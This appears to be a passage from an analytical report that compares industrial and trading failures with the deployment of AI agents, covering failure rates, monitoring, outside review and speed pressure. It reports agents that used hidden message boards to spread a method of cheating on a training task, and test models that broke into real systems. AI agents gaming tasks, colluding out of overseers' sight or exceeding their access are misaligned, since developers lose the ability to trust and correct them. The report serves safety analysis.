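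The number of agents probably mattered more than their speed. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting such a board, the chance that at least one would do so is 70 percent. Once a board existed, the other agents could read what the first ones had found instead of discovering it themselves, so one agent's violation became a common-cause failure. The type of agent may also have mattered, since most of the activity came from an internal model that the investigators describe as highly persistent.

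The agents worked fast by human standards and found their general method of cheating within four hours. At a tenth of that speed, they would have needed 40 hours, and someone who read the logs every morning could have caught them before they found it. But the attack lasted days even at full speed, and OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Measured from that first sign, the intervention time was about two months. As at Knight, a slower process would have helped only if someone had been monitoring it.

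It is unknown whether OpenAI's staff skipped a check of their own, because the company and the investigators agreed to leave safeguards out of the inquiry. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but not the powers of an aviation investigator. A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued that AI companies should grant investigators the kind of access the NTSB has, or be compelled to by law.

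### Comparing the answers

| Case | Did pace or pressure cause the first error? | Did anyone skip a required check? | Did automation spread the harm first? | Would a slower process have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No finding of haste, but a fixed start date | No, Knight required none | Yes, after 89 minutes of unread warnings | Slower release, probably not; slower trading would have cut the loss |
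| 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Pressure over cost and schedule probably contributed | Boeing ignored a test result and withheld information | Yes, by repeating one action | Only if engineers had used the time to question their assumptions |
| Door plug, 2024 | Workers described pressure; the NTSB blamed training and oversight | Yes, perhaps unknowingly | No | Possibly |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The company had chosen a fast release method | No, an automated check was faulty | Yes, within 78 minutes | Mostly, if slower means in stages |
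| AWS, 2025 | No, one program was too slow | No, a check ran too early | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No deadline reported; an unsolvable task and a score | The agents broke rules; the inquiry did not cover staff | Yes, but over days | Only with someone watching |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | No sign of it | No, the tests used weaker machines | Yes, within two hours | No |

The most consistent finding is that automation spread the harm, which it did in six of the seven cases. This is partly a selection effect, because investigations tend to follow failures that do a great deal of damage, and those are more likely to have spread quickly. An error that a clerk soon notices and corrects is seldom investigated. The findings on pressure and skipped checks are more mixed, so these cases do not support the idea that haste causes every large failure.

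These investigations can't refute a link between speed pressure and failure either, because they had different purposes. The SEC had to establish that Knight broke a rule about controls, which didn't depend on whether the programmers were tired. CrowdStrike, AWS and Microsoft wrote their own accounts for customers who might sue them, and had little reason to discuss their staff's deadlines. Congress could demand Boeing's internal messages, which may be one reason speed pressure is much more visible in the MAX case.

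Hindsight, however, can make ordinary work look reckless. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of medical cases. Some read that the patient had suffered temporary harm, and others read the same case with permanent harm. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. An investigator who knows that 346 people died will interpret a countdown clock differently from a visitor who saw it in 2015. Anyone who looks for haste after a failure will find some, because nearly every large project has a deadline.

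Investigations of single failures don't compare them with successes at the same pace. Any other broker that joined the New York Stock Exchange's programme on 1 August 2012 worked to the same date as Knight, but regulators had no reason to write an order about a release that went well. Airbus and Boeing were racing each other, and the Airbus A320neo entered service in 2016 without a comparable disaster. CrowdStrike had released earlier files of the same type just as fast, and they did no harm.

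The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers. This would produce more and better case studies. To calculate a failure rate, the companies would also have to count the runs in which an agent gave up on an unsolvable task. At least one agent in July read about the attack on the message board, judged it malicious and refused to take part.

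## How far the evidence applies to AI deployment

Flying became safer per flight as airlines automated, but airlines used certified aircraft, kept each design for decades and counted every departure. Firms that deploy AI agents can rely on few of these arrangements. The older evidence could lead people to underestimate or overestimate how often AI agents will fail and how severe the failures will be.

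| Feature | Aviation, trading and industry | AI deployment | The older evidence is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exposure | Public counts of flights and trades | Few public counts of actions | Too hopeful |
| Stable design | Decades for aircraft, weeks for trading programs | Weeks or months | Too hopeful from aviation, about right from trading |
| Certification and incident reporting | Strong in aviation, weaker in trading | Mostly the developer's own tests | Too hopeful from aviation |
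| Limits on actions | Machines with narrow functions | Whatever access the operator grants | Too hopeful for agents with broad access |
| Reversibility | Crashes and injuries are permanent | Operators can undo most actions | Too gloomy for most actions |
| Intervention time | Almost none in fast trading | Seconds or more for one agent, far less for a large team | Too gloomy from trading, except for large teams |
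| Common-cause failure | Shared parts, but different pilots and workers | Many copies of one model | Too hopeful |
| Checking | People tire and lose attention | Programs can check every action | Too gloomy |

### The missing denominator

The AI Incident Database collects cases mostly from news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million to 300 million. If all the incidents had come from those users, the number per user would have fallen by almost half. But many cases involve deepfakes or scams, in which the software did what its user wanted. The count can also rise because journalists take more interest.

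The number of users is a poor measure of exposure, since one agent working overnight may take more actions than a thousand people asking for recipes. A useful failure rate would need the number of actions agents took, broken down by what the agents had permission to do, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person approved it. For corner-cutting, the denominator would be the number of times a rule obstructed an agent's goal.

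AI companies have logs from which they could calculate failure rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains one of the few published counts with a denominator. It concerns tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet.

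Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which makes the rate one in 120 million. This rate is about 2,500 times lower, presumably because most of the added transcripts offered no opportunity for a break-in. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because the tests involved hacking and the models ran without their usual safeguards.

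People also disagree about what counts as an agent's failure. According to a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the faulty setup explained the break-ins better than misaligned goals did, but later backed away from that claim.

Companies could estimate how many incidents a scan misses by planting realistic fake incidents in the logs. If a scan finds 80 of 100 planted incidents and four real ones, the best estimate is that there were five real incidents and the scan missed one.

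### Models that change every few weeks

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. An airline may fly one type of aircraft for 30 years and learn from every accident involving it. AI developers are more like the trading firms that replaced their programs every few weeks.

The large number of actions a model takes partly makes up for its short time in use. If a model's agents take 10 million actions a day, 36 days without a serious failure are enough, by the 3/*p* rule, to show a failure rate below one in 120 million. But this works only for failures that someone would notice and for the conditions that arose in those 36 days. The defect behind Microsoft's November outage, for example, did no visible harm for more than three months.

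Developers also rely on the record of earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with its previous models makes severe hidden misalignment (behaviour or goals that conflict with what the developer intended) unlikely in newer ones. This is reasonable if little has changed between models, but decades of safe flights in older versions of the Boeing 737 provided no evidence about MCAS. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in abilities and behaviour with scale as a limitation of its assessment.

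### Certification and outside review

American law does not require a regulator to approve an AI model before its release. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but the most detailed outside checks are still voluntary for the companies.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out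 of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Newer aircraft are safe because of envelope protection, which works just as well when an aircraft becomes faster. But safety that depends on an AI model's limited ability disappears as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR saw much more evidence for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This is a legitimate commercial reason, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, whereas American aviation investigators normally publish their evidence.

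Outside review has still been useful. METR judged that an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed low risk but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

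Certification would need an agreed standard as well as access. Aircraft regulators can specify how rare a catastrophic failure must be. For AI, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control.

### Limits and reversibility

Amazon's mobile robots can only move shelves, but an AI agent with a computer can do anything its account permits. Limits outside the model are stronger than instructions alone, because agents in experiments broke rules that they could state correctly.

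*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment with no internet access. A separate program checked every command and file edit before it was carried out, much as a pre-trade limit on an exchange checks an order before it executes.

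Outside limits can also fail without anyone noticing, as they did in the tests where Claude broke into real systems. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Operators can reduce this danger by regularly testing the limit with requests it should block.

Reversibility is a clearer advantage. In Anthropic's earlier study of nearly a million agent actions, Claude classed only 0.8 percent as irreversible. A firm can therefore hold only the irreversible actions for approval, which cuts approvals by more than 99 percent. The remainder may still be too many for people to review. At 10 million actions a day, 80,000 would be irreversible, and if each reviewer cleared ten an hour for eight hours, the firm would need 1,000 reviewers.

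### Intervention time and human involvement

An agent that takes three seconds over each action is 300,000 times slower than a trading program that acts in 10 millionths of a second. Evidence from trading therefore overstates the risk from a single agent, whose supervisor can often stop it in the middle of a task. This advantage shrinks when many agents work together. Martin's team produced about 2 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in 28.7 hours. That is more than 19,000 a second, too fast for anyone to read the agents' work as they wrote it.

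An earlier version of the proof had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. The later team worked without a researcher's direction, though it started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project. The software also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of how much time remained, which is a mild form of speed pressure.

Customers will also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. A supervisor who needs a minute to understand a problem could have up to 2.5 times as many actions to undo in this mode.

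Most AI work still involves people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole. Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Someone can steer a change without reading the result, so this figure does not measure how many changes a person checked. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers had to approve the AI-generated code. Approval gives them a chance to intervene, but the evidence on software review suggests they may not always have time to use it well.

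### Checks that do not tire

The experiments on complacency showed that people pay less attention to a dependable machine when they have other work. But an AI monitor can examine the millionth action as closely as the first. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts selected by an automatic filter. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed 77 years.

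In Jiang and Tang's experiments, AI agents satisfied fewer constraints as their tasks grew longer, which looks like fatigue. But an operator can replace an agent with a fresh copy every few minutes, which is impossible with a tired pilot. Operators can also add AI reviewers within minutes when a queue grows. The queue model therefore overestimates delays for work that AI can check.

How much automated checking helps depends on the work. A computer could check every step of the Fermat proof, so the agents could work fast without making the proof less reliable. A computer can also check whether an invoice payment matches the order. It is much harder to check whether a hospital's new rota is safe, and an AI reviewer may miss the same problem as the AI that wrote the rota.

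Developers can also test an AI system on one scenario 10,000 times, change a sentence and repeat the test, whereas Boeing could not put thousands of crews through the same MCAS fault. Ten thousand runs give about a 95 percent chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 3,300 runs. This advantage is smaller for models that recognise tests, but developers can still learn a great deal about ordinary mistakes, which a model has no incentive to hide.

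### Many copies of one model

Two clerks who check the same payment have different training and habits, but two copies of an AI model share nearly all their weaknesses. Safety engineers describe this with the beta-factor model. If each of two checkers misses an error with probability *p*, and a fraction β of those misses has a cause that affects both, then

probability that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

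Suppose two checkers each miss 1 error in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 error in 10,000. If a tenth of each checker's misses have a shared cause, both miss about 11 in 10,000, and if half do, about 50. A firm that used its clerks' record to predict how well two copies of a model would check each other could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Using models from different developers should lower β, though the models may have learned from much of the same text. Evaluators can measure β for a particular pair by giving both models the same planted errors and comparing the ones they miss.

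Shared equipment is another common cause. Martin reports that more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this problem and provided the loose coupling that Perrow's theory recommends. But all 1,000 agents still used the same model, database and gateway.

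Agents can also fail together because of how they interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might combine to produce harmful results across a group. Testing agents one at a time would miss this, much as testing trading programs individually would have missed the Flash Crash.

One advantage of identical copies is that once developers find a fault, they can fix it in every copy at once, while an airline has to retrain its pilots a few at a time. But a bad update can do harm just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's did, so developers still have reason to release fixes in stages.

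### Speed pressure on developers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

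Both accounts could be true. If a computer runs the same test in an hour that used to take a person a week, the developer has saved time without testing any less. To check whether the shorter process finds as many problems as the longer one, developers could keep testing for two months after a release and publish any problems they find in that time.

Google also faced criticism that spring for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published a safety document. The company said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. A late document is weak evidence of rushed testing, but it prevents outsiders from checking the testing before people start using the model.

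OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an actual failure. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, to the point of validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive acts. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later and finished about a day after that.

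OpenAI admitted this was the wrong decision, but did not blame a deadline. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate the testers' unease. The company has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the measurements look good. The case is better evidence of too much trust in measurable results than of haste. It also shows the value of being able to reverse a release, although OpenAI could not take back the advice people had already received.

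Faster development may increase the pressure to shorten tests. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building new models had contributed to a faster launch schedule. Suppose a model takes 20 weeks to build and four to test. If AI cuts the building time to eight weeks, testing grows from a sixth of the schedule to a third, and a manager who wants an earlier launch will next look at shortening the tests.

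After the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

The nearest measured parallel to a rushed AI release comes from drug regulation. Since 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for its decisions on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the weeks just before these deadlines, and compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

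Compared with other drugs, those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious. These estimates are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The 95 percent confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, that range would correspond to between 2.6 and 36 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline.

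FDA staff replied that the study's data contained errors and that the difference was not statistically significant once they corrected the errors. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data and said the association still held. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that deadlines had cut short the last stage of discussion.

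Difficult drugs could explain part of the association, because they take longer to review and are more likely to be approved close to the deadline. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after a missed deadline should have had at least as many problems as those approved just before it. Comparing approvals just before and just after the deadline is therefore a better test than comparing quick reviews with slow ones.

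Speed pressure may be a bigger problem for AI than the comparison with FDA review suggests. AI developers decide when to release products they hope to sell, whereas FDA reviewers do not profit from an approval and can miss the target date. However, a developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within a day. A similar study of AI would need each model's planned and actual release dates and its later safety problems, but companies seldom publish the planned dates.

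### Will institutions slow risky uses?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the technology improves quickly. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to change their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in medicine and other safety-critical fields because of regulation, liability and the consequences of mistakes. They also argue that people can use audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to keep control without approving every action.

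"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that companies may compete by neglecting safety, but points out that this has happened in many industries and that governments have usually been able to regulate it. Competition can also reward caution. Among driverless taxi companies, Waymo expanded gradually and survived, while Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents.

Independent testing can come after a system is already in use. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its developer's own tests. Hospitals had already adopted it when independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms.

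The opposing view is that rivals will not leave institutions enough time. Anthropic's study of agent groups argues that current institutions assume that oversight happens at human speed, and that some could come to include only agents where agents are faster or cheaper. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company promised to announce any change. Mowshowitz quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk.

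Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He defended its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises standards for the whole industry, and listed a delayed model among the sacrifices Anthropic had made. But the strategy depends on staying at the frontier. A company that follows it has safety reasons both to slow down and to keep up, and the reason to keep up becomes stronger whenever a rival releases a better model.

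Each view fits some uses better than others. A hospital that buys a faulty AI system may face lawsuits and a regulator. A software company that lets agents change its code usually doesn't need permission, and outsiders may bear much of the harm. An AI developer using agents for its own research has even less outside supervision and more to gain from speed. The drug study also suggests that a regulator with its own deadlines does not remove speed pressure.

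Measuring each year what share of actions agents take without human involvement in each kind of work would help settle the dispute. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that share should stay low in medicine and other dangerous work until operators know the failure rates. If their critics are right, it should rise fastest where firms compete most closely, whether or not anyone has measured the failures.
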